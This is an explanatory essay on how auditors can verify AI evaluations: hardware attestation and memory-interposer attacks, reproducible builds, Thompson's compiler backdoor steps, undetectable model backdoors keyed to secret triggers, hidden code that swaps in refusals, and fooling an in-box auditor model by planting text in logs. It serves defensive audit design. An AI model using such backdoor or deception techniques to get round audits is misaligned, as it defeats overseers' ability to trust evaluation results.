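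Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can decide later which attestation it believes. But this makes the weights and the questions less safe, since one broken system is enough to leak them. Suppose each of $n$ systems has a probability $p$ of being broken, independently of the others. An auditor that insists on matching results from all of them will accept a forgery only if all of them are broken, but a single failure exposes the secrets:

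$$P(\text{forgery}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With three systems and $p$ at 10%, the chance of a forgery falls from 10% to 0.1%, while the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 27%. A developer might reasonably refuse that trade-off. The chance of a forgery also falls by less than these figures suggest, because the failures are not independent. In 2025, researchers used much the same method against both Intel and AMD.

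### Attacks by the machine's owner

A cloud customer usually worries about other customers or an administrator who works through software. But an audited developer may own the data centre, and so could open the machine. The memory chips sit on removable modules, so someone can insert a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a module and the rest of the computer to observe the encrypted data passing through.

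Earlier researchers had estimated that this would cost around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, did it for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment. When server processors encrypt memory, the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer who can't decrypt it can still recognise repetitions. The team used this weakness to recover the key used to certify an Intel machine's attestations, while Intel's own checks still rated the machine as fully up to date.

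With that key, the researchers could sign reports for software that was not running in a trusted execution environment. They also ran GPU work without protection and passed the check by presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. Attestation therefore no longer showed what had run on either company's system. On AMD's latest server processors, they recovered secret keys from inside a protected virtual machine. The physical step takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a developer has on its own machines.

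Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its protection does not cover physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any countermeasures. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

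The attack in *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) goes further. It uses an interposer, built from $159 of parts, to stop the memory from storing new data, so the processor later reads the old data and treats it as new. The old data still decrypts correctly. Intel's and AMD's server processors can't detect the substitution because they don't guarantee *freshness*, meaning that what the processor reads from memory is what it last wrote there. Makers gave up this guarantee to protect much larger memories. Earlier attacks on this generation of memory could only observe its traffic, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

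One of the DDRop demonstrations is very similar to substituting an encoder. The researchers started a virtual machine on an Intel processor, running software of their choice, and overwrote its measurement with that of a trusted program. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. A developer could likewise run VS.Encode′ with the measurement of VS.Encode. The maker can cancel a stolen key's certificate once it discovers the theft, but this attack doesn't involve stealing a key, because the chip signs the false report itself. Intel's stronger optional mode, which blocks some of the other DDRop attacks, doesn't prevent this one.

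Some recent attacks don't require opening the machine. *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor on an AMD server can interfere with the protection as it starts up, then read protected memory and forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can read data from AMD's protected virtual machines, which could expose the weights and the test questions. AMD gave that flaw an official vulnerability number. But AMD's *TDXRay*, a response to research on Intel's system, treats attacks that work out secrets from patterns of memory use as known behaviour that AMD's protection doesn't cover either.

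Hardware makers can often fix flaws that attackers exploit through software. The auditor then has to reject reports from machines without the update. It also has to reconsider results based on earlier reports, which may be worth little if the flaw would have let anyone with the right software forge them.

### Companies and rival states

The attacks are a strong argument against relying on this hardware when the developer has the machine to itself, but a weaker one against using it in commercial audits generally. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages deter most people from tampering with servers. A company that wanted to cheat would have to involve some of its technicians, any of whom might report it. It also couldn't plausibly call the tampering a mistake, as it could with a missing check in a program, because an interposer has to be installed deliberately.

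The auditor can make tampering harder by choosing where the test runs. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of trusted execution environments, mostly blockchain projects, now want evidence that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list. An AI auditor could require a machine that the developer rents and can't physically access. The auditor would then also have to trust the company that runs the data centre, which in the case of AWS Nitro also designed the protection.

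Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use trusted execution environments to offer private AI services, so they have their own commercial reasons to pay for better security. Gloria Z hopes auditors could build on the same systems, since an auditor checks an attestation in much the same way as a customer's phone does. Companies would then have much less to add for an audit than if they built something new. However, an attestation covers only one virtual machine and does not show what else the developer runs.

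Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, compare today's AI market to the market for used cars before odometers, when buyers had to take the seller's word for a car's mileage. They think hardware could let a developer prove that its model had passed a test without revealing anything else, but that current hardware isn't good enough. They propose adding a separate processor to AI chips, inside an enclosure that responds to tampering by wiping its secrets and disabling the chip. They estimate that about $30 million and three years would get the technology far enough for industry to take over. Part of their case was that cryptographic proofs required far too much computation for AI, which is less true since FlashProve.

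Rival states would need much stronger guarantees than companies do. A government that wanted to hide a dangerous model could tamper with its data centres before any inspector arrived, and might be able to pressure a chipmaker or steal its keys. Gloria Z thinks relying only on chipmakers from one country is probably unacceptable, and sees the secrecy of chip design and manufacture as the biggest obstacle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Intel's and AMD's guarantees don't cover even attacks by a hobbyist with a soldering iron, so it is hard to see how a treaty could depend on their current processors.

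Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the designs of security chips, and some commercial products already use them. A rival state could study a published design for hidden weaknesses, but it would still need a way to check that the factory had followed it. Engineers can also derive a chip's key from tiny accidental differences in its silicon, so the maker doesn't have to install one.

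## Is it enough to publish the verifier's source code?

Attestation gives an auditor the hash of the program that ran, but the auditor can't tell from a hash what the program does. To find out, someone has to read its *source code*, the text that programmers write. A developer could therefore publish the source code of the encoder and all the other test software.

There is a good case for publishing the source code. Anyone could search it for bugs and backdoors, including people the developer didn't choose. An auditor and a developer that distrust each other could agree on the exact code before the test. As Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) point out in *They don't care about this*, only a few people would have to do the work. Most users can't check a program themselves, but a few experts can, and they can publish the hash that everyone else should expect.

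Cai and colleagues published the algorithm for VS.Encode, but a developer can still run VS.Encode′ instead. Publication helps only if the auditor can confirm that the program that ran implements the published algorithm.

### From text to running program

Before a computer runs source code, a program called a *compiler* usually translates it into an *executable*, a file of instructions for the processor. The developer then releases the executable and loads it onto a machine. They can cheat at any of these stages, and each needs a different remedy.

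| Stage | What can go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The text contains a bug or a backdoor | Review |
| Compiling | The executable does something the text doesn't | Reproducible builds and independent compilers |
| Release | The developer gives one auditor a special version | A public log of releases |
| Running | The machine runs a different executable | Attestation |

Gloria Z warns that an attested hash and open source code together give little assurance if nobody can verify that the executable was built from that source. The auditor would know that program X ran and that source code Y is harmless, but not that X was built from Y.

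### Rebuilding the program

A build is *reproducible* if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical executable. The auditor can then compile the published code, hash the executable and check whether the hash matches the one in the attestation. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the practice, says that several outsiders can do this independently and agree on whether someone has tampered with a build.

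Most programs fail this test for mundane reasons. If an executable stores its compilation date, builds from Monday and Tuesday have completely different hashes even though they do the same thing. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) lists timestamps six times among the common causes, followed by the names of the folders where the compiler found its files. An auditor who sees only that the hashes differ can't tell whether the cause is a date or a backdoor.

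Programmers can solve these problems if they make it a priority. Debian, a free operating system made up of tens of thousands of software packages, has worked on them for more than a decade. By May 2026, volunteers could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in its next release, according to Levsen. That month, *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian's software would block new packages that can't be reproduced and existing ones that stop being reproducible. Gevers (2026), who made the announcement, later added that some packages would get exceptions. Levsen thinks the last few per cent are "a political decision and nothing technical".

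F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, is stricter with apps that their makers have marked as reproducible. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) explains that F-Droid doesn't publish such an app if it fails the check. Reproducibility is worse for Python, the language of most AI test software. *No Snake Oil* (2026) cites a study that found generally low rates of reproducibility across several collections of packages, including Python's main one, where timestamps were again the leading cause of failure.

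Programs that run in trusted execution environments ought to do better, because their users rely on comparing hashes. Wilde and colleagues examined 115 of these programs, most from a public list of open-source projects and the rest from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. The makers of only 27 provided both the source code and a hash or executable to compare it with. The researchers tried to rebuild those 27. They got a matching hash for seven by following the public instructions, including the program that the messaging app Signal uses to find a user's contacts. Three more matched after the makers supplied missing details. The other 105 of the 115 programs, or 91%, were not reproducible.

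The missing details were often trivial. A Microsoft program matched only when the researchers compiled it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. Another project's instructions named a different operating system from the one its developers had used to build the official version. Two database and web-server products could not match by design, because every build generates a new security certificate that becomes part of the hash.

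These failures look more like neglect than deceit. Ten of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed said they didn't prioritise or even consider reproducibility. Three of the seven commercial projects that used tools designed for reproducible builds passed, compared with three of the 57 that didn't specify a build tool. An auditor could probably get reproducible builds, at least of the test software, by making them a condition of the test.

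The auditor could also compile the encoder itself and insist on an attestation with the compiled file's hash. But a dishonest auditor could then add code that copies the developer's secret design. If the build is reproducible, both parties can compile the agreed source code and check that they get the same file. If it isn't, they could run the compiler inside a trusted execution environment that attests to the hash of the compiler's output, an idea from Hugenroth and colleagues that Wilde and colleagues describe. They would then have to trust the chip instead of whoever compiled the program.

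### A backdoor that no source code contains

Two people who compile the same source code with the same compiler can get identical executables that both contain a backdoor. Ken Thompson described how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use the existing compiler to build the next one.

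Thompson began with a harmless example. In C, the code `\v` stands for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. The first time programmers add `\v` to the compiler, they have to write the number 11 in its source code. Once they have compiled that version, they can replace the 11 with `\v`, because the new compiler already translates `\v` into 11. Later compilers still produce the number even though it no longer appears in any source file.

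A backdoor can survive in the same way.

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source code: when compiling the program that checks passwords, make it accept an extra password too.
2. The attacker adds a second rule: when compiling the compiler, insert both rules.
3. The attacker compiles this source code and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source code.

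Anyone who now compiles the compiler's clean source code with the official compiler gets another corrupted compiler. A reviewer can read every line of the password program and of the compiler and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people who use untrusted code. In an audit, the corrupted compiler could recognise VS.Encode and produce VS.Encode′ instead. The auditor would then receive false answers even though the build was reproducible and the attestation matched.

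Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, develops a test that can expose this attack. It needs a second compiler, $B$, which can be slow and need not resemble the suspect compiler, $A$. Write $s_A$ for the published source code of $A$, and $c(s, k)$ for the executable that compiler $k$ produces from source code $s$. In the simplest case, $A$ is supposed to be the result of compiling $s_A$ with an earlier copy of itself. The auditor then computes

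$$X = c(s_A, B), \qquad Y = c(s_A, X)$$

and checks whether $Y$ and $A$ are identical.

$X$ will almost certainly differ from $A$, because two compilers rarely choose the same instructions. But $X$ comes from the same source code as an honest $A$, so the two should behave the same way. If they do, then $Y$, which $X$ produces when it compiles $s_A$, will be identical to $A$, which $A$ produces when it compiles $s_A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's two rules, the comparison will fail, because $B$ didn't have those rules to insert and so $Y$ won't contain them.

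Wheeler proved the method correct and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which is widely used in industry, and a small one with a deliberate backdoor. The proof assumes that the auditor can trust $B$, the computer and the program that compares the files, meaning that the auditor has good reason to think nothing hidden in them affects this particular test. The compiler under test must also give the same output every time. A mismatch can therefore have an innocent cause. When Wheeler tested a small C compiler, a defect in how it handled certain 8-bit numbers caused a mismatch.

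This assumption is much easier to satisfy than trust in $A$. An attacker would have to corrupt $A$ and $B$ in compatible ways, and Wheeler notes that $B$ could be a secret compiler that its owner never releases. An auditor and a developer could each repeat the test with a compiler they chose. They would learn only that the executable matches the source code, not whether the source code is harmless. A backdoor could also be hidden below the compiler, for example in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, where Thompson says it would be almost impossible to find.

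### Public logs of releases

A developer with a reproducible build could still keep a second version for one auditor. A *release log*, a public list of the hashes of all approved programs, makes this harder. Its maintainers can add entries but can't remove them without anyone noticing.

The best-known example in AI is Private Cloud Compute, which runs Apple's AI features when they are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a user's phone encrypts each request so that only machines with an attested hash in the log can read it. Apple promises to publish the executable behind each hash within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant software updates are out. An Apple employee who wanted to copy users' requests would have to list the altered program in public and eventually release it to researchers. This leaves permanent evidence but doesn't prevent the theft, and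 the altered program could run for up to 90 days before Apple has to publish it.

According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can download each release, run and modify it in a simulated server, and check the log for inconsistencies. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

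But Apple publishes source code for only some of the components. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026) complain that the executables are opaque and lack the labels that help readers navigate them, and that nobody can reproduce the builds. So Apple has strong evidence about which executable runs but much weaker evidence about what is in it. Many open-source projects have the opposite problem.

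In 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Nvidia and Intel chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says it will publish all the executables that run there too, and that a second log lists the hardware. For components that could leak users' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Google Cloud says it worked with Apple to open-source the software that hosts the service, so that outsiders can inspect it.

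An auditor could demand a similar log for test software. If the developer had to log the encoder's hash before the test and use the same encoder for every auditor, one careful auditor could expose a backdoor that the others had missed. The auditors would also have to compare their copies of the log, because a developer could show each auditor a different one.

### How much code can an auditor check?

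Åkesson's winning entry in the Underhanded C Contest hid a fatal flaw in about 60 lines of code. A real AI service depends on an operating system, chip drivers and mathematical libraries that total millions of lines, and no auditor can read all of them as carefully as a 60-line program.

*Formal verification* offers more certainty than reading the code. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that the code meets an exact specification for every possible input. The classic example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. Its first full proof was finished in 2009 and took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Researchers later extended the proof to the executable, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

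Formal verification used to take too much work for most audits. AI models now write long machine-checked proofs, so the work required is probably falling quickly. The encoder is a good candidate for verification because it is small and has a precise job. Most AI test software is harder to verify because nobody has an exact specification of, for example, a harmful answer.

AI models can also read code and look for flaws, but without a machine-checked proof the auditor has to trust the model. An auditor that asks an AI company's model to review that company's code is again relying on a program the developer controls. Using models from several companies would be better, but a report of no flaws is still weak evidence, since the models may have missed some.

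### Deception in the weights and data

Even perfect source code can give false results if the developer controls the files it reads. Suppose a published program loads a model's weights, runs the test questions and computes a score. The developer hides a list of prepared answers in the weights file, arranged so that the program's ordinary arithmetic picks them out. The auditor can read every line of the code and rerun it, and will still get the same false score. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list as an unsolved research problem how to test for code and data designed to fool someone who repeats part of a computation.

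The model itself may also contain a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell customers a guaranteed approval. It therefore builds a model $\tilde{h}$ that behaves normally, together with a secret key that lets it turn any application $x$ into a nearly identical $x'$ with the opposite result:

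$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

where the model outputs 1 to approve and −1 to reject.

Their first construction works for any model and uses a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks whether the least important digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, it reverses its decision, and otherwise it answers exactly as the original would. To find a single application on which the two models differ, the bank would have to forge a signature, so no practical amount of black-box testing will reveal the backdoor.

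Someone examining the model's weights might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give two further constructions that stay hidden even from an auditor with the weights and the training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can distinguish those numbers from honest ones.

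These stronger proofs cover only two simple methods, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues claim more than these proofs show when they call backdoors in classifiers impossible to detect, and they don't prove that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. But their results do rule out any general guarantee that an auditor with full access will find a backdoor if there is one. A developer with such a backdoor wouldn't need a malicious encoder. Every program would be genuine and every hash would match, and the model would refuse to discuss weapons unless the question included the right key.

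Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to disable a backdoor without finding it, all with limits.

- The auditor supplies the random numbers, and the developer proves that it trained the model with them. This suits a customer who only wants to rent computing power. It is much harder when the trainer also chooses the method, as AI developers do.
- The auditor trains the finished model a little further. The signature-based backdoor can survive this.
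- The auditor adds random noise to every input, which spoils a signature in the last digits. A developer that knows how much noise to expect can hide the signature in larger changes.

Gloria Z leaves open whether the weights can stay secret without weakening an audit. The answer seems to depend on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can establish which program ran without seeing the weights, since the program treats them as numbers to multiply. But even published weights may not be enough to establish whether the model is safe.

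### Secrets and published tests

Publishing a test can also make it easier to cheat. A developer can train on published questions. Even if the questions stay secret, the developer can learn their format from the test program and make the model behave well whenever it sees that format, much as Volkswagen's cars cut their emissions when they detected a test.

This is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not the program. VS.Checker's steps are already public, and only the auditor's random numbers are secret. An auditor can likewise publish its test program, commit to the questions in advance and vary their wording and format at random. An auditor can't use a test for long if it works only until the developer sees the program, because the developer is usually the one running it.

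The software that runs a leading model may contain years of work on speed and cost, so its developer could reasonably refuse to show it to competitors. The developer could instead let a few inspectors read the code under a confidentiality agreement, and rival states could inspect it together. Apple let outside auditors and selected researchers use its research tools before it opened them to everyone, and it still releases its source code under a restrictive licence.

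A few inspectors will find fewer flaws than the public might, and everyone else has to trust their competence and independence. The developer can partly address this by letting the inspectors compile the code they have read and publish the hash of the compiled program. Other people still couldn't read the program, but they could check each attestation against that hash to see whether the developer had run the version the inspectors approved.

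## Does it help if an outsider runs the code?

If an auditor only reads the developer's code or checks its hash, the developer still controls the machine that runs it. Someone else could run the tests, but the developer would then have to trust that person or machine with its secrets. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, by Chaki, Schallhart and Veith, proposes a compromise for companies that buy software from suppliers, in which a sealed server does the auditor's work and the developer controls everything that leaves it.

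### The amanat protocol

In this setting the auditor is the buyer, such as a carmaker, which receives the executable but not the source code. Chaki and colleagues set two requirements. *Conformance* means that the executable and the audit's verdict came from the same source code. *Secrecy* means that the auditor learns nothing about the source code beyond what the executable and the verdict reveal.

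The server is named after amanats, nobles held hostage to guarantee an agreement. A human expert whom the auditor trusts could do the same job, but would have to move permanently into the developer's factory and let the developer read all outgoing mail, which few experts would accept.

1. The auditor gives the server a secret signing key that the developer never sees. It also signs the agreed checking program and compiler, and the server won't run any others.
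2. The server picks the random numbers it will need for its signatures and sends them to the developer in encrypted form.
3. The developer sends the source code. The server checks it, compiles it, and signs the executable and the verdict together.
4. The server returns everything to the developer, along with the key that decrypts the random number it used. The developer repeats the check and the compilation, confirms that the results and the random number match, and decides whether to forward them.
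5. The auditor checks the signature.

The server works on the source code itself, so nobody needs an encoder. The developer can't replace the checking program or change the verdict. The developer also can't submit a repaired copy and sell the faulty one, because the signature covers the executable that the auditor receives. Cai and colleagues' scheme lacks this last protection.

The second step protects the developer. The server's signatures involve a random number, so the same message has many valid signatures. Suppose the auditor wants to learn ten yes-or-no facts about the source code, such as whether it uses a certain algorithm. A dishonest server could write the answers as ten bits and try random numbers until the signature ended in those bits, which would take about 1,000 attempts. The developer would see a valid signature and forward it. To prevent this, the server has to choose its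 random numbers before it sees the source code. It also has to use them in a fixed order, because a free choice among 1,024 numbers would again convey ten bits. The numbers are encrypted because learning them early might help the developer forge signatures.

In the printed protocol, the developer decrypts the random number with the key that the server reveals, but is not required to check that this key matches the public key from the second step. With ElGamal, the encryption scheme that Chaki and colleagues suggest, decrypting with the wrong key produces a different number and no error. A dishonest server could try false keys until one gave it a convenient number. The developer already has the public key, so it can easily make the check.

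If the product fails after the audit and a court demands the source code, the developer could still cheat by handing over a scrambled version, with no comments and meaningless names, that compiles to the same executable. Chaki and colleagues suggest adding the source code's hash to the verdict, so that only the original will match.

The protocol suits formal verification better than it suits most AI tests. To repeat the check, the developer needs the auditor's checking program, including any test questions in it. The developer can also revise a product that fails and try again, and the auditor sees only the version the developer forwards. Retries don't weaken a proof that covers every input, but if the check is a fixed list of questions, they let the developer adjust the product until it answers those questions correctly.

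### Where to put the server

Chaki and colleagues consider two places for the server. A third party could house it, and would only have to guard the machine, without knowing anything about verification. But the source code would then leave the developer's premises, though in encrypted form. Alternatively, the server could sit in a sealed box at the developer's site. The auditor, or someone it trusts, would inspect the seal after the check and before anyone uses the product. Chaki and colleagues think a developer would have no business reason to break a seal that someone will inspect.

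That seems right for a carmaker's supplier, which would lose a customer if the inspector noticed. The argument is weaker when a single forged verdict is very valuable, because a developer that extracted the signing key could forge an approval for any product. Replacing the sealed box with an ordinary protected processor wouldn't help much, because the auditor would still need the seal to keep the developer from opening the machine.

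Cai and colleagues objected that a shared server gives attackers another target, and that anyone who took it over could get both the source code and the signing key. Their own scheme has no such server. But the sealed server avoids the computational overhead of homomorphic encryption and runs ordinary tools at normal speed.

Chaki and colleagues rejected heavier cryptography as impractical because someone would have to turn much of the checking software into an enormous circuit. They also expected developers to resist any method whose secrecy they couldn't understand intuitively. Their own argument for secrecy is easy to follow, because the developer can read, delay, change or drop every message the server sends.

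### Secret models and secret questions

AI researchers have tried something similar, using a trusted execution environment instead of the sealed box. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software.

The model was kept on a server at Anthropic and the questions on a server at the institute. Each had a fake version that the other side could look at, and a researcher used the fakes to write the test program. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the program, and could check the attestation of a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud. The machine received the model and the questions over encrypted connections, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes. Moving files and computing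 took 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest reaching agreement.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed the central goal of protecting both sides' confidential material. Neither side used real secrets. GPT-2, which OpenAI had released years earlier, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture.

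Google DeepMind and its partners reached that goal in 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, covering subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

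| | 2024 trial | 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Unpublished prompts |
| Cloud | Microsoft | Google |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Could the evaluator read all the test code? | Yes | No |

The last two rows matter most for a malicious encoder. Trask and colleagues, in their report on the 2026 tests, explain that both sides may have secrets in their code as well as in their data. They propose that each side show most of its code and hide the rest. Software then confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the machine. A hidden part could multiply matrices, for example, but couldn't open a network connection. Rewriting Gemini's software to meet this rule was too much work for the project, so AVERI agreed to a test in which it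 couldn't inspect some of Google's code.

Even if Google had followed the rule, the rule would have protected AVERI's prompts better than AVERI's result, because code can falsify a result without a network connection. Using only approved arithmetic, hidden code could detect a question about weapons and return a refusal in place of the model's answer. Nobody has suggested that Google did this, but AVERI would have had trouble ruling it out.

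Google also supplied the model, the cloud and the service that signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. They add that outsiders can read the source code of the protected machine's operating system but can't reproduce its builds, which use private signing keys.

The auditor could reduce this dependence by renting the machine from another company. In OpenMined's system, whoever rents the machine can switch it off but gets no other privileges, so the developer would lose little control. But it would still have to send its weights to a cloud it doesn't run, which might belong to a competitor.

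Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU, and the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the system to clusters, but they say legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. A standard contract and a test program that several auditors had already approved would probably save more time than faster chips.

### An AI model as the outsider

These tests work when someone can write the auditor's question as a program. An auditor may also have questions that require reading internal files, such as whether the developer trained a model on the private notes the model writes while reasoning. The answer may be spread across thousands of files that the developer won't show to anyone.

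An *auditor in a box* is an AI model that runs inside a trusted execution environment and reads such files for the auditor. The two sides agree on the model, its instructions, the files it will read and the form of its answer, and both sign the plan. They can limit the answer to yes or no. At one question a week, the answers then reveal at most 52 bits a year, about as much information as six typed characters.

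Programmers released a working prototype in 2026. It uses a model with public weights so that both sides can examine it, but this also lets the developer search its own copy for a sentence that makes the model answer "no", then plant that sentence in a log file. A secret model would be harder to fool, but the developer would have to trust it. The auditor could have trained it to raise a false alarm whenever it saw a certain technique, which would reveal that the developer uses that technique. If five models from different suppliers decided by majority vote, three of them would have to be trained this way for the plan to work.

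The model will also make mistakes. If it wrongly reports a violation, the developer can submit further evidence that only the model, inside the box, has to see. A dishonest developer could use the same procedure to try one explanation after another until the model accepted one. A public list of rejected appeals would at least show that this was happening.

A developer that chooses the files can leave out the damaging ones. The box could fetch files from the developer's systems itself, but someone would have to check that it was connected to the right systems. A "no" from the box applies only to the files it has read, so the developer could still be doing the forbidden thing elsewhere. An insider is more likely to notice that.

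### Outsiders inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began letting outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members received company equipment and workspace and can use Anthropic's internal tools.

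The main argument for this arrangement is that a test of the finished model comes too late and covers too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk also depends on things that no model test can measure, such as whether the company's monitoring covers everywhere the model runs and how staff respond to its alarms.

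OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators also face the problem of replaceable code. The METR team sees Anthropic's records on Anthropic's computers through Anthropic's software, and any of these could in principle show it something false. But this deception would be much harder to maintain than a malicious encoder. An encoder has to answer a fixed set of requests consistently, while a false internal system would have to stay consistent through months of unplanned questions and match what hundreds of employees say in meetings and messages. If the employees used the false system too, it would disrupt their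 work. If only the evaluators used it, somebody would have to build and run a second version without any colleague reporting it.

Access to internal records can also expose a misleading statement when no program is at fault. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one case. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, which METR could read, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and said that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's statement was defensible, and an auditor with only the public version would have had no reason to question it.

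### What evaluators may publish

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's conclusions. It can require METR to remove evidence, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed in November. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

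METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, which is better than silent omission, but they still can't check the reasoning. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together, so another expert might have read it differently.

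Redaction can cause this problem even when the company doesn't abuse it. Details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors and are also the best evidence of how fast that research is moving. One remedy would be a second evaluator with the same access that reports only whether it agrees with the first.

### Can the evaluator stay independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have to withdraw.

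The essay also objects to a comparison that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made with the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't send its government supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

This last objection seems the most serious, because it would apply to any evaluator, however honest. An evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, and readers can't tell whether it did. The evidence for actual capture is weaker. METR published the ties that SE Gyges quotes, and in its November report it publicly disagreed with how Anthropic had presented its own figures. But the disagreement was mild, and the arrangement has not yet been tested by a finding that would stop an Anthropic product launch.

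Outside evaluators also depend on developers financially, though to a lesser extent. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. An evaluator that paid market rates for everything would be more independent but could afford to do less.

Developers worry that an outsider will leak their secrets. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its network and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left open by mistake. METR believes that neither group got any sensitive information, but it counted both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

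METR also limits what its own staff know. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename even when talking to each other. This reduces the damage one careless or dishonest employee can do, but it probably also means fewer colleagues can spot a mistake in the assessment.

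Having an outside evaluator work on the developer's premises and equipment lowers the risk of a leak, because the secrets stay there. But the evaluator then has to rely on the developer's machines. An evaluator with its own copy of the model could run any test with its own software, but attackers would then have two places to steal the model from.

### Auditing a company that may be lying

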